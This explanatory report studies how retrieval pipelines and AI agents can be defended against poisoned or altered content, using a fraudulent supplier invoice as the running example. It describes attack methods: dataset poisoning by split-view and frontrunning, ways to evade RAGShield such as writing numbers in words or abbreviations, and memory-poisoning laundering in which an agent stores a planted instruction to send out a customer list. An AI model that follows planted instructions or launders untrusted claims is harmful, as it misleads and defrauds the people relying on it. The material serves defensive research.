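GuardRAG's first stage could make matters worse by discarding the true record if an attacker planted an altered copy and left the original in place. All 100 of Patil's real pairs were similar enough to count as duplicates under a cut-off of 0.98, so GuardRAG would probably keep only one of the two records. It would keep the altered copy if the search ranked that copy higher. Patil proposes extracting the numbers and comparing them across sources.

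### What each check can catch

| Attack | Centroid check | Cluster check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off-topic text | Often, if the collection covers other subjects | No, if there is only one |
| Several texts supporting one false answer | Rarely | Usually, unless the attacker varies them enough |
| One relevant false document | Rarely | No |
| An edited number | No | No |

A cluster check is worth having in a system that searches pages many people can edit, where someone might plant several texts at once. As with other detectors, an alarm should go to an employee rather than trigger automatic deletion, which could remove the genuine invoices that show Norvane's real account.

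## Comparing versions over time and claims across sources

Altering one number in a document barely changes its embedding, but software that has an earlier copy can find the change immediately by comparing the two. It can also extract the number and look up the same fact in other sources.

### Three kinds of comparison

The strictest comparison uses a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that software calculates from every byte of a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. If the company stores the hash of the Norvane invoice on arrival and recalculates it before payment, it will detect any change made in between. The hash won't show what changed, and re-saving the PDF without editing it can also produce a different hash.

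A text comparison lists the words that differ between two versions, which suits documents that people revise, such as contracts. It would find one altered digit in fifty pages, although a reviewer could miss that digit among hundreds of harmless rewordings. The older version should be the last approved one rather than simply the previous one, because an attacker could spread a change over several small edits. The comparison misses anything the parser drops.

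A claim comparison extracts particular facts and compares only those. It ignores rewording, but it depends on the extraction being right. The three methods give very different results on Norvane's December and January invoices:

| Comparison | Both invoices genuine | January invoice has the thief's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | Different | Different |
| Text | Invoice number, dates and amounts differ | The same differences, plus the account |
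| Account number | Same | Different |

A hash is useful only for a file that should stay the same. In a series of invoices, only the third comparison distinguishes the fraudulent invoice from an ordinary month's invoice.

### Checking a changed bank account

The company can compare the account on a new invoice with Norvane's past invoices and with its supplier register, where staff record accounts they have confirmed by phone. Using both helps because they can disagree:

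| Past invoices | Supplier register | Likely explanation | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | Match | Nothing has changed | Pay, if the other checks pass |
| Differ | Differ | Fraud, or a genuine change that nobody has confirmed | Hold the invoice and call Norvane |
| Differ | Match | A confirmed change, or tampering with the register | Look for the record of the call |
| Match | Differ | An old invoice template, or tampering with the register | Hold the invoice and call Norvane |

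The false alarms occur when a supplier really has changed banks. If the company had 3,000 suppliers and 2% of them changed banks each year, it would make about 60 calls a year. Past invoices are little help in checking the total and due date, which vary from month to month, but the company can check those against the purchase order and the contract.

### Content that changes before anyone uses it

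*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) covers a similar problem in AI training data and describes two attacks that exploit the timing of data collection.

Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images themselves was expensive and legally risky. People who wanted to train a model downloaded the images later, after some of the domains had expired. An attacker could buy those domains and supply different images, which is called *split-view poisoning*. Researchers found that in 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a share that had been enough for some attacks in earlier research. They bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the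 attack.

The other attack, *frontrunning*, targets snapshots of pages that anyone can edit. Wikipedia published a snapshot twice a month and copied articles into it in a fixed order, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. A false edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, though bans and limits on editing speed would probably prevent an attack on that scale.

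Checking hashes detects split-view poisoning but not frontrunning. If the dataset's maintainer records each image's hash when first collecting it, a replacement image won't match. In a frontrunning attack, the false edit is already in the article when Wikipedia makes the snapshot, so a hash of the snapshot will match the poisoned text.

Checking hashes also rejects a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, even if they had only been resized or re-encoded. *Perceptual hashes*, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would discard fewer, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

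Frontrunning calls for a delay instead. English Wikipedia took an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism. If it copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker who made a false edit at the start would succeed only with articles copied before an editor removed it:

share of articles protected ≈ 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would remove 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

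A supplier portal has the same weakness if the company copies bank details from it just before each monthly payment run. A thief with a stolen password could change Norvane's bank details shortly before the run and change them back afterwards. Holding every change for a few days and notifying the contact already on file would give Norvane time to object.

### What later practice and research added

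Six of the datasets now come with hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool can check them. The hashes help only if people check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from US security agencies and their allies, recommends both hashes and delayed or randomised snapshots. It also recommends that dataset maintainers periodically download the content again and review any changes. In January 2026 Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, ended its mid-month snapshots and began publishing monthly snapshots from a new process alongside those from the old one, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). This halves the opportunities to frontrun the old process, but the announced changes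 don't include a random order or a review period. The 6.5% estimate describes the old process and may not apply to the new one.

For general web crawls, there is often no trusted earlier copy to compare with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined false text posted in comment sections, which may already be on a page when a crawler first visits. They estimated the chance that such text would end up in training data by multiplying three figures: the share of pages with comments, the share of comments that survive conversion to plain text, and the share of those pages that pass the quality filters:

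0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues, which is feasible with automated posting. The real number of attempts could be higher, because the rate comes from simulated comments and the 3.4% counts all pages with a comment system, including any that restrict who can post.

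*AI Data Security* suggests that users of web crawls should trust a claim only if it appears on many sites. Graf and colleagues' result weakens this defence, because one person can post the same claim on thousands of sites.

A company's own copies of web pages are safer than a third-party archive, whose operator can alter what it stores. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found that the operator of archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, had inserted a blogger's name into some of those copies, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper for Wikipedia editors. English Wikipedia, which had cited the site nearly 700,000 times, decided to remove the links. Anyone who had kept their own copy or hash of a page could have detected the change.

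### Changes between checking and acting

Content can also change in the seconds between when an AI agent reads a page and when it acts. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tests this with 66 tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Three measures combined, including monitoring for changes, reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) recommends that web-browsing agents check the page again immediately before they act, which shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

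The invoice pipeline can avoid the problem by saving one copy of the file, then reading, checking and paying from that copy, but an agent working on a live web page can't do this.

### How RAGShield checks a claim

Patil's RAGShield compares numbers across documents. It was designed for US government guidance and works in four steps:

1. Use hand-written patterns to find each dollar amount or percentage, and record it as a claim with an entity (standard deduction), an attribute (single filer), a value (15,000) and a unit (US dollars). If a sentence doesn't name the entity, take it from a nearby sentence.
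2. Look up the entity, attribute and unit in a registry of claims from other documents. If nothing matches, try again without the attribute, then look for values within 15%.
3. Exclude matches from the same source and calculate how many of the others agree.
4. Label the claim.

agreement = other sources with the same value ÷ all other sources found

| Other sources found | Agreement | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
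| None | – | Unverified |
| One, with the same value | 1 | Unverified |
| One, with a different value | 0 | Suspicious |
| Two or more | Above 0.8 | Verified |
| Two or more | Above 0, up to 0.8 | Disputed |
| Two or more | 0 | Suspicious |

Suppose an insider adds a document that gives the deduction as $15,500 when three other sources give $15,000. The agreement is 0/3, so RAGShield labels the claim suspicious and gives the model a passage with the accepted value instead. A thief's account for Norvane would get the same label if the register and the archive counted as two sources. But the fallback in step 2 could cause false alarms, because without the attribute the software might compare Norvane's euro account with its sterling account.

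RAGShield also has a calendar of expected changes and flags any change outside the expected period. US tax figures, for example, normally come out in October or November and take effect on 1 January. The company could do this for contract prices that change every January, but not for suppliers' bank details, which don't change on a schedule.

### The 430 attacks

Patil built a registry from 2,742 passages in five publications of the US tax authority (IRS). The passages contained claims about 199 items, 86 of which appeared in at least two passages. Patil made five false versions of each of those 86, raising the amount by $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or lowering it by about 3% to imitate an earlier year's figure.

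None of the 430 attacks succeeded against RAGShield, while 82% got past a check based on embeddings. A smaller test used 100 attacks and included Patil's own versions of three published defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| RAGPart | 90% |
| TrustRAG | 89% |
| RobustRAG | 88% |
| Embedding check | 79% |
| RAGShield | 0% |

The perfect score on the IRS documents is less impressive than it looks, because every attack changed a number that the software had already extracted and that also appeared in another passage. Once the software has extracted $15,500 and found $15,000 elsewhere, its rules always flag the difference. The test left out the other 113 items (57%), which appeared in only one passage. If an insider edited one of those in place, the software would have nothing to compare it with.

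Extracting the claims is the harder part. RAGShield found all 25 claims in 12 test passages, but also five extra ones, a precision of 83.3% (25/30). On the IRS passages, it linked 99.8% of the numbers to an entity, up from 40.5% for the first version. Patil improved the patterns by studying the numbers the first version missed in those same passages, so the rate on new documents would probably be lower.

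The tests provide almost no evidence about false alarms. RAGShield flagged none of 100 harmless passages, but these came from general Wikipedia text and contained no government figures for it to check. Patil doesn't report how many genuine claims in the IRS publications RAGShield would have flagged.

### Attackers who know about the registry

Patil also tried seven ways of getting past RAGShield in 139 tests, and 30.9% of the attempts succeeded. Three of the methods always worked: spelling the number out in words, giving it as a percentage of last year's figure, and abbreviating it, as in "$15.5K". The other four never worked, so the average understates the risk from an attacker who knows the system and would choose a method that works.

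In every successful attempt, the software failed to extract the number, so it had nothing to compare. Patil argues that a model is also less likely to repeat a number written in an unusual way. That may be true of the very small model in Patil's tests, but today's leading models handle "$15.5K" easily.

The company can avoid this weakness by checking the finished record instead of the invoice. The payment system needs an account number in the standard format, so the software can compare the number that will go to the bank, however the thief writes it on the invoice.

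An attacker can also put false claims in the registry first. RAGShield detected 83.3% of false claims both when all three sources were correct and when one was false. With two false sources, the rate rose to 87.5%, but Patil notes that some of these alarms may have flagged the correct value. With all three false, the rate fell to 45.8%.

The first of these figures contradicts a theorem in the same paper, according to which three correct sources guarantee a detection rate of at least 99.5%:

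recall × (1 − (1 − precision)³) = 1 × (1 − 0.167³) ≈ 0.995

The theorem assumes that extraction errors in different sources are independent. But the same set of patterns processes every source, so it is likely to make the same mistake in all of them.

A single false source among three is enough to make both values disputed, because the true value has an agreement of 2/3 and the false value 1/3. A true value can count as verified despite one false source only if there are at least six other sources, including the false one (5/6 ≈ 0.83).

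### First sightings and urgent corrections

A registry can't check a fact it has no record of, such as the account on a new supplier's first invoice. RAGShield would label the account unverified, which is accurate but leaves the company to decide whether to pay. If a thief sent the invoice and the company pays it and adds the account to its records, later invoices will be checked against the thief's account, and the real supplier's account would look suspicious. Staff should therefore confirm a supplier's first account as carefully as any later change.

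Urgent corrections are difficult because a true new value looks exactly like an attack. In July 2025 a new US law raised the 2025 deduction in Patil's example from $15,000 to $15,750 for single filers, months before the usual announcement period. With three older sources in the registry, RAGShield would have labelled the first correct document suspicious and replaced its figure with the outdated one.

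Further correct documents would not settle the matter quickly. If the registry kept both the old and the new claims, the agreement for the *n*th document with the new figure would be:

(n − 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This first exceeds 0.8 at the fourteenth document. Norvane's archive might hold years of invoices that list the old account, so a genuine change of account could remain disputed for years.

The remedy is to stop counting old documents once someone has confirmed the change. A register can store one current account for each supplier, with the date it took effect and the name of the person who confirmed it. Changes outside the expected dates should go to a person who can check with the original authority, and the software should not substitute the old value in the meantime.

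### Sources that copy one another

Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources could have disagreed. Suppose a clerk copies the account number from Norvane's first invoice into the register, and the accounting system copies it from there. All three will match, but the company has only one source, so if the number on the invoice was false, all three are wrong.

Patil treats sources as independent if they publish a value through different channels, even when they all repeat one official decision. Comparing such sources can show that someone altered one copy, but not that the original was wrong. The standard in the test on IRS documents was even looser, since two sections of one publication could count as separate sources.

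A planted claim can also spread to other documents. If an employee copies a false bank notice into a supplier summary and a model extracts it into a database, a registry could count three sources when there is only the original notice. Software should count a claim's separate origins rather than the documents that contain it, which requires a record of what each document drew on.

### Claims that are not numbers

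Software can test whether two account numbers or company names are the same, so these can go in a registry. It is much harder to tell whether two descriptions of a liability clause conflict. Comparing every pair of documents also soon becomes impractical, since 10,000 documents make about 50 million pairs. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) therefore uses language models to look for conflicts only among the documents retrieved for a question, and describes even this as a significant challenge.

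*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measures how often honest sources disagree. Its system, CLAIRE, searches Wikipedia for evidence against a statement and has a language model judge whether the two conflict. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of those, so about half the alarms were false. The researchers concluded that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. In a larger set of confirmed contradictions, just over half were numerical, and many of those were dates or other numbers off by one.

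Even a perfect contradiction detector would therefore raise many alarms about honest mistakes. If 3.3% of the facts in a collection conflicted by accident and one in 1,000 was an attack, only about 3% of the alarms would be about attacks. The best automatic system in the study had an AUROC of only 75.1%.

CLAIRE was more useful as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with their usual tools. The company could use a similar tool to show a contract manager two clauses that seem to conflict and let the manager decide.

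## Provenance records: what an origin label proves

To count how many separate origins a claim has, software needs each document's *provenance*, a record of where it came from and what people or programs have done to it since. An employee who sees the label "from Norvane" on an invoice might think it means that Norvane sent the invoice, that nobody has altered it, or that its contents are true. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and no provenance record can prove that the contents are true.

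### Four kinds of record

The weakest record is the author field inside a file, which proves nothing because anyone can fill it in.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anyone can use. Signing software hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's software hashes the file again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. Changing even one signed byte makes the check fail. A *certificate*, issued by an organisation the recipient trusts, links the public key to a name.

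A valid signature on the invoice shows that someone with Norvane's private key signed those exact bytes. It doesn't show that the signer was entitled to use the key, or that the contents are still correct. An old signed invoice still passes the signature check even if Norvane has since closed the account it lists. A thief who registers a company called Norvane Supplies might get a genuine certificate in that name, so the software should compare the certificate with the one on file for the supplier.

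A *C2PA manifest* is a signed history of a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A manifest contains statements about the file, such as which program created it, and hashes that tie these statements to its content. Under the group's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), a successful check means that the statements belong to the file, have the correct form and have not been tampered with. The specification calls this kind of verifiability "authenticity", which many readers would take to mean that the content is true.

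The signature on a document may not identify its sender. Since January 2024, C2PA's default list of trusted certificates has covered hardware and software rather than people and organisations. A manifest on the Norvane invoice would therefore usually identify the program that made the PDF, and a thief could use the same program.

The receiving system can label a document by the channel that delivered it, such as email or a supplier portal. The sender can't change this label by editing the document. But the label identifies only the last step in the delivery, so a false invoice that an employee forwards will appear to come from that employee.

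| Record | Evidence of who sent it | Evidence that it is unaltered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author field | None | None |
| Digital signature | Identifies the key that signed it | Detects changes to the signed bytes |
| C2PA manifest | Usually identifies a program or device | Detects changes to the parts it covers |
| Channel label | Identifies the account or connection that delivered it | None |

Knowing that an invoice really came from Norvane makes its account number more likely to be right, but it doesn't prove it.

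### C2PA for PDFs and text in 2026

C2PA now supports the main file formats used for invoices. In a PDF, the manifest is an embedded file that can describe the whole document or a single object, such as a logo. C2PA's *Content Credentials* also lets the sender add an ordinary PDF signature that covers the whole file, including the manifest. Office files are ZIP archives, and their manifests include a hash of each file inside. Adobe's *Collaborative PDF* (2025) lists further features planned for an ISO standard on PDFs, including how to handle manifests in encrypted files.

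Plain text has no obvious place for a manifest, so version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, encodes it as a run of invisible Unicode characters that survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, point out that this breaks Unicode's rules for those characters. A pipeline that removes invisible characters to protect its model will also remove the manifest. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that implements the method in version 2.4, the specification reserves this method for cases where nothing else is feasible.

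More documents are likely to carry manifests. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes a change in August 2026 that automatically adds them to content created or edited with Adobe's AI tools. These manifests record which AI system someone used and when. The company could learn from one that Norvane's clerk had used AI to draft an invoice, but not whether the account was right. A missing manifest isn't suspicious, since many legitimate programs don't add one.

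*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes serious weaknesses in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification. The specification doesn't require software that verifies manifests to check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate. Someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The researchers also replaced timestamps without detection and changed parts of files that the hashes left out, such as a photo's GPS location. One image stopped passing the checks within about a year although nobody had changed the file.

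The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their main examples are all images, and none shows an altered account number in a signed PDF. The revocation problem would still matter for invoices, because Norvane would revoke the certificate if someone stole its key.

### A valid signature on a false number

Patil proves that checking signatures does nothing to stop an insider who has a valid signing key. Suppose the insider changes a US benefit rate from $943 to $993 a month and signs the edited document. The signature matches the new content, so the document passes. For this attacker:

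attack success rate with signature checks = attack success rate with no defence

A dishonest clerk at Norvane could do the same by replacing the account ending in 2291 and signing the invoice as usual. The invoice would come from Norvane, and nobody would have altered it after signing, but the payment would go to the clerk.

Signatures are still useful because they stop people who have no key and link a false document to a particular key, which helps investigators. The proof also assumes that one valid signature is enough. If a change of bank details needed signatures from two people, one dishonest employee couldn't approve it alone. Patil's remedy, the claim registry, doesn't depend on who signed.

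### How a label gets lost

Suppose Norvane sends a signed PDF that quotes a letter from somebody claiming to represent its new bank. The letter, which Norvane's staff believed, gives the account ending in 7730. The company's software labels the file "Norvane, signature valid".

1. **Parsing** creates new text that the signature doesn't cover. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that any format conversion invalidates the hashes in a C2PA manifest, even if an image looks the same. The pipeline therefore has to check the original file and store the result separately. Even then, a valid signature doesn't rule out hidden text, because the sender signs that as well.
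2. **Segmentation** copies the document's label to every segment. The quoted letter now has Norvane's label, although somebody else wrote it.
3. **Merging** combines segments from several documents into one entry about Norvane. If the entry can have only one label, choosing the most trusted hides the doubtful source, while choosing the least trusted eventually makes most entries untrusted. Even a full list of the entry's sources wouldn't show which of them supplied the account number.
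4. **Summarising** produces a new sentence, "Norvane's account ends in 7730." The company's own model wrote it, so the software may label it as internal.

*Laundering* makes untrusted content appear trusted by summarizing it, passing it through a trusted tool or repeating it. A stranger's claim then looks like a company's own knowledge.

### Three ways to launder a claim

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, June 2026) studies laundering in AI agents that save notes in one session and use them in another. For example, an agent might read a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves the instruction in its own words, and when someone asks about backups weeks later, it sends the list.

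Louck identifies three routes, which could all affect the Norvane account:

- *Self-summary:* the agent rewrites the false notice as its own note.
- *Trusted-tool echo:* the agent passes the false account to a trusted tool, such as a supplier lookup, which returns it in its output.
- *Manufactured corroboration:* the thief plants several notices so that they seem to confirm each other.

Louck calls a defence *malleable* if an attacker can use these routes to raise the trust that it gives an item. The possible labels, from lowest to highest, are untrusted, agent and trusted. If D(x) is the label that a defence gives to item x, and τ(x) is the item after any sequence of the three transformations, the defence is malleable if for some x and τ:

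D(τ(x)) > D(x)

A defence is non-malleable if no sequence of steps can raise any item's label without approval from the user or a genuinely trusted source.

Louck's proposed design, TMA-NM, labels each item when it arrives, according to the channel it came through. Anything derived from an untrusted item is also untrusted, including a summary of it or the output of a trusted tool that received it. Before a payment, the software checks whether the account number came from an untrusted item. If it did, the software allows the payment only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the account or the user approves. The approval works once, for that exact account and amount, so a thief can't get one account approved and then substitute another.

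The labels are kept in a record separate from the text that the model rewrites. Louck tested this with Mem0, a memory system that rewrites and merges what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half of the 96 trials without the defence and in none with it.

### What the theorems prove

Louck built a small formal model with three stored items, up to two sessions and a requirement for two trusted sources. A program then checked every state that the model could reach. The security condition was that an untrusted item must never cause a consequential action, such as a payment, without the required confirmation or approval. Louck states three theorems about this model:

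1. A defence is malleable if it decides from an item's content, or from a record of derivation that depends on content. The program found an attack that stores an untrusted item, paraphrases it and then acts on it.
2. If the system doesn't fix an item's origin when it stores the item, an attacker can break the security condition.
3. If the system does fix the origin, and raises trust only through independent trusted sources or the user's approval, the condition holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

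To extend the third theorem to larger systems, Louck had the program start from every state of the small model that met a slightly stronger condition, including states the system could never reach. No single step from these states broke the condition. Louck argues by hand that this also holds for any number of items and sessions, and leaves a fully computer-checked proof for later.

The first theorem shows that content checks can fail, not that they usually do. The third theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the rule that allows an action is the security condition itself. The program usefully confirmed that no other step, such as paraphrasing, gets around the rule, but it couldn't check whether a real company would label its documents correctly.

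### The laundering benchmark

Louck then tested the design and three existing types of defence with eight language models. *Content scoring* judges whether an item looks harmless. *Lineage* tracks which earlier items each new item came from. *Capability controls* limit what data can do within a session, but the version tested assumes that stored memory is clean.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded |
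| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Capability controls | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Content scoring stopped every direct attack but did no better than no defence once the attacker had laundered the claim. This follows from Louck's scoring rule, which accepted a value if any supporting item looked harmless or if two items agreed. Louck wrote the test versions of all three existing defences, so the results are better evidence about these kinds of rule than about particular products.

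Tuning the rules didn't solve the problem. In a smaller test, a language model scored each item for maliciousness. Settings that allowed every legitimate action let through at least 25.9% of laundering attacks, and the only setting that stopped all the attacks also blocked every legitimate action. A stricter lineage rule blocked every action whose source was unclear, including legitimate ones. It stopped laundering by self-summary, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded.

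TMA-NM scored 0% partly because the test gave every item the correct label and the design refuses unconfirmed values from untrusted items. The more useful result is that it still allowed every legitimate action that had two trusted confirmations. When a legitimate action lacked them, it asked the user, which for the company would mean a phone call to Norvane.

### When the label is wrong on arrival

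All of Louck's guarantees depend on data being labeled correctly when it arrives. Suppose the company treats its supplier portal as a trusted channel, and a thief uses Norvane's stolen password to enter the account number ending in 7730. The software would label that number as trusted.

Louck argues that requiring two trusted sources limits the damage from one compromised channel. That is true if the compromised source is used only to confirm an account number from an untrusted document. But the published rule requires confirmation only for values that came from untrusted items. The thief's account number came from the compromised trusted source, so the software would allow the payment without a second source. A dishonest employee could exploit the same gap.

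The company can narrow the gap by treating every new bank account as untrusted, whether it arrives through the portal, in a signed invoice or from a member of staff. It could still trust the channel for less risky fields, such as a supplier's postal address.

### When the confirming sources aren't independent

Louck also tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted sources, using three of the models:

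| Sources the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 2 | 67% |
| Two related sources, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two related sources, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 3 | 0% |

The related sources belonged to the same *domain*, meaning that one organisation or system controlled both. Counting them as one worked because the software had a record of the connection. In a real company, the supplier register and the accounting system might belong to different domains but both hold a number copied from the same false invoice. Louck's definition of independence excludes sources that share data in this way, but the software can apply it only if someone has recorded the link. Louck acknowledges that hidden links remain a risk.

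A better pair would be the supplier register and a confirmation from the bank that the account belongs to Norvane. Even these would rarely agree just after a genuine change of bank, because the register would still list the old account. The company would then have only one confirmation and would need to ask someone. Louck hasn't measured how often routine actions have two independent trusted sources, so the number of extra approvals is unknown.

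### Protecting actions but not answers

Louck's guarantee covers consequential actions, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data. Untrusted content can still influence an answer, and it often did in the tests under every defence, including TMA-NM. The design's only remedy is to show the user where the information came from.

An extracted record is unprotected until software acts on it. The model can read a false invoice and write 7730 in the account field without breaking the security condition, which is checked only when the payment system tries to use the number. A false notice period in a contract record might never be checked, because a manager could read it and decide to renew the contract without any software acting on it.

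Even for payments, the protection works only if the label stays attached to the value. A record with only four fields has no room for labels. If the payment system treats everything from the extraction pipeline as trusted, the pipeline becomes a trusted tool that repeats the thief's number. The software also has to identify which document supplied a value, and Louck notes that it could fail to do so if a model assembled an account number from several fragments.

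The company should therefore store with each value the file, segment and channel it came from. The payment system should read this source record before paying, and hold the invoice if the record is missing.

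## Trust scores by source, and what they can and cannot do

Software that records where each value came from can give some sources more weight than others. Many systems do this with a *trust score*, a number that determines how much a segment counts and is based wholly or partly on the segment's source. The company might give its supplier register 0.9 and emails from outside 0.3, so an account number in the register outweighs one in an email.

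### What the number means

A score of 0.9 could mean that 90% of what a source states is true, that outsiders can't easily write to the channel, or only that the source's segments should rank above segments from a source scored 0.8. To test a probability of truth, someone would check whether about nine in ten statements sampled from sources scored 0.9 are true. To test a rating of a channel, they would look at who can write to it. To test a ranking priority, they would check whether it leads to better answers.

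Formulas often mix these meanings. The AI memory system that Karunanidhi tested gives untrusted material a score of 0, material of unknown origin 0.5, internal material 0.7, privileged material 0.85 and system material 1. Web pages and tool output count as untrusted, and the user's own conversations as internal. Karunanidhi stresses that these labels describe only the channel the material came through, and an untrusted statement may be accurate. The software still adds the scores to a ranking formula as if they measured something on a scale, even though 0 doesn't mean false and 0.5 doesn't mean an even chance of being true.

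Even a genuine probability can mislead if it is an average over the wrong statements. Suppose the company has received 10,000 invoices from known suppliers, and 9,990 gave the right account, so the channel is 99.9% accurate. But only 20 of those invoices gave a new account, and ten of those new accounts were false. The right score for an invoice with a new account, which is the only kind the company needs to worry about, is 0.5.

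### One document, several authors

Software often copies a document's trust score to each of its segments, as it does with origin labels. This works if one author wrote the whole document, but many business documents have more than one author.

Suppose Norvane signs a supply contract with an annex of delivery charges that its staff pasted from a haulier's website. The charges get Norvane's trust score although someone else wrote them. The annex is good evidence of what Norvane agreed to, because Norvane signed it, but much weaker evidence of what the haulier charges now, so a single score can't be right for both questions.

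An email that quotes a stranger is a clearer problem. Suppose a colleague forwards a change-of-bank notice and writes above it, "Does this look right to you?" If the pipeline puts the notice in its own segment, that segment gets the colleague's trust score but leaves out the question that expressed doubt about the notice. The software could look for the marks that mail programs put around quoted text and give the quotation a lower score. But a sender can delete the marks, so text without them may still be a quotation.

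On a wiki page, the revision history can show who wrote each word. Suppose a trusted finance clerk writes "Norvane's account ends in 2291", and someone else changes the four digits. An average of their scores, weighted by how much each wrote, would stay high because the clerk wrote most of the sentence. Using the score of the least trusted contributor avoids this, but then anyone who can edit the page can lower the score of a true sentence by moving a comma. It is better to score the digits separately, according to who last changed them.

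### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Software can also estimate scores from the documents themselves. *Truth discovery* is the name for methods that work out which sources are accurate and which claims are true at the same time. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied the idea to the web at Google. They define a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives is correct. The basic procedure has four steps:

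1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each fact, calculate how likely each value is, given which sources support it.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If every source has accuracy A and there are n possible false values, each extra source in favour of a value multiplies its odds by:

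n × A ÷ (1 − A)

If each source has an accuracy of 0.8 and there are ten possible false values, each source multiplies the odds in favour of the value it reports by 40. If three documents correctly list Norvane's account as ending in 2291 and one lists it as ending in 7730, the true account leads by two sources, so the odds in its favour are 40², or 1,600 to 1.

This calculation assumes that the sources are independent. If the thief puts the same false notice on five pages and the software counts each page as a source, 7730 leads by five to three, and the odds are 1,600 to 1 in its favour. The next round can then raise the estimated accuracy of the thief's pages and lower that of the three honest documents. Dong and colleagues knew of methods for detecting copied sources, but wrote that scaling them to billions of web sources was still an open problem. A company has far fewer documents to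 check, but a thief can reword each copy to make it harder to detect.

Extraction errors cause a different problem. In one example from Dong and colleagues, four web pages gave Barack Obama's nationality as American, two gave it as Kenyan, and two didn't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality read the pages and returned "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times in total. Simple counting would make the two answers equally likely and attribute the programs' mistakes to pages that didn't make them. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) notes that automatic extraction often violates a key assumption of this field, that sources state the facts attributed to them. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the accuracy of the sources and the programs separately. An invoice pipeline would need to do the same, or a supplier whose invoice layout causes parsing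 errors would get a low trust score.

The researchers used 2.8 billion extracted facts to score 119 million pages. On a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.439 with default starting values and 0.693 with starting values based on facts from Freebase, a large public database. Freebase also supplied many of the answers used for scoring, so this may overstate the gain. Still, the result suggests that scoring by agreement works better when it starts from some facts known to be right, such as bank account details that staff have confirmed by phone.

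Ideally, each source would have a separate score for each kind of fact, but there is seldom enough data. The extraction programs found fewer than five facts on 74% of the pages. The researchers therefore merged small sources into larger ones, for example by scoring a whole website instead of one page. The company would have to do this too, since Norvane may change banks only once in ten years. But merging Norvane's bank notices with everything else it sends would bring back the misleading 99.9%. A criminal who took over Norvane's email account would also be trusted because of Norvane's past accuracy.

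### The false-memory experiment

Karunanidhi's August 2026 experiment with planted false memories also tested how well source scores protect an AI assistant. It used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in a chat history of about 250 exchanges. For each question, a model wrote a plausible wrong answer and three short, ordinary-looking exchanges containing it. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the planted number was 15. The attack was weak because the model wrote the exchanges in a single attempt, without testing them against the search software.

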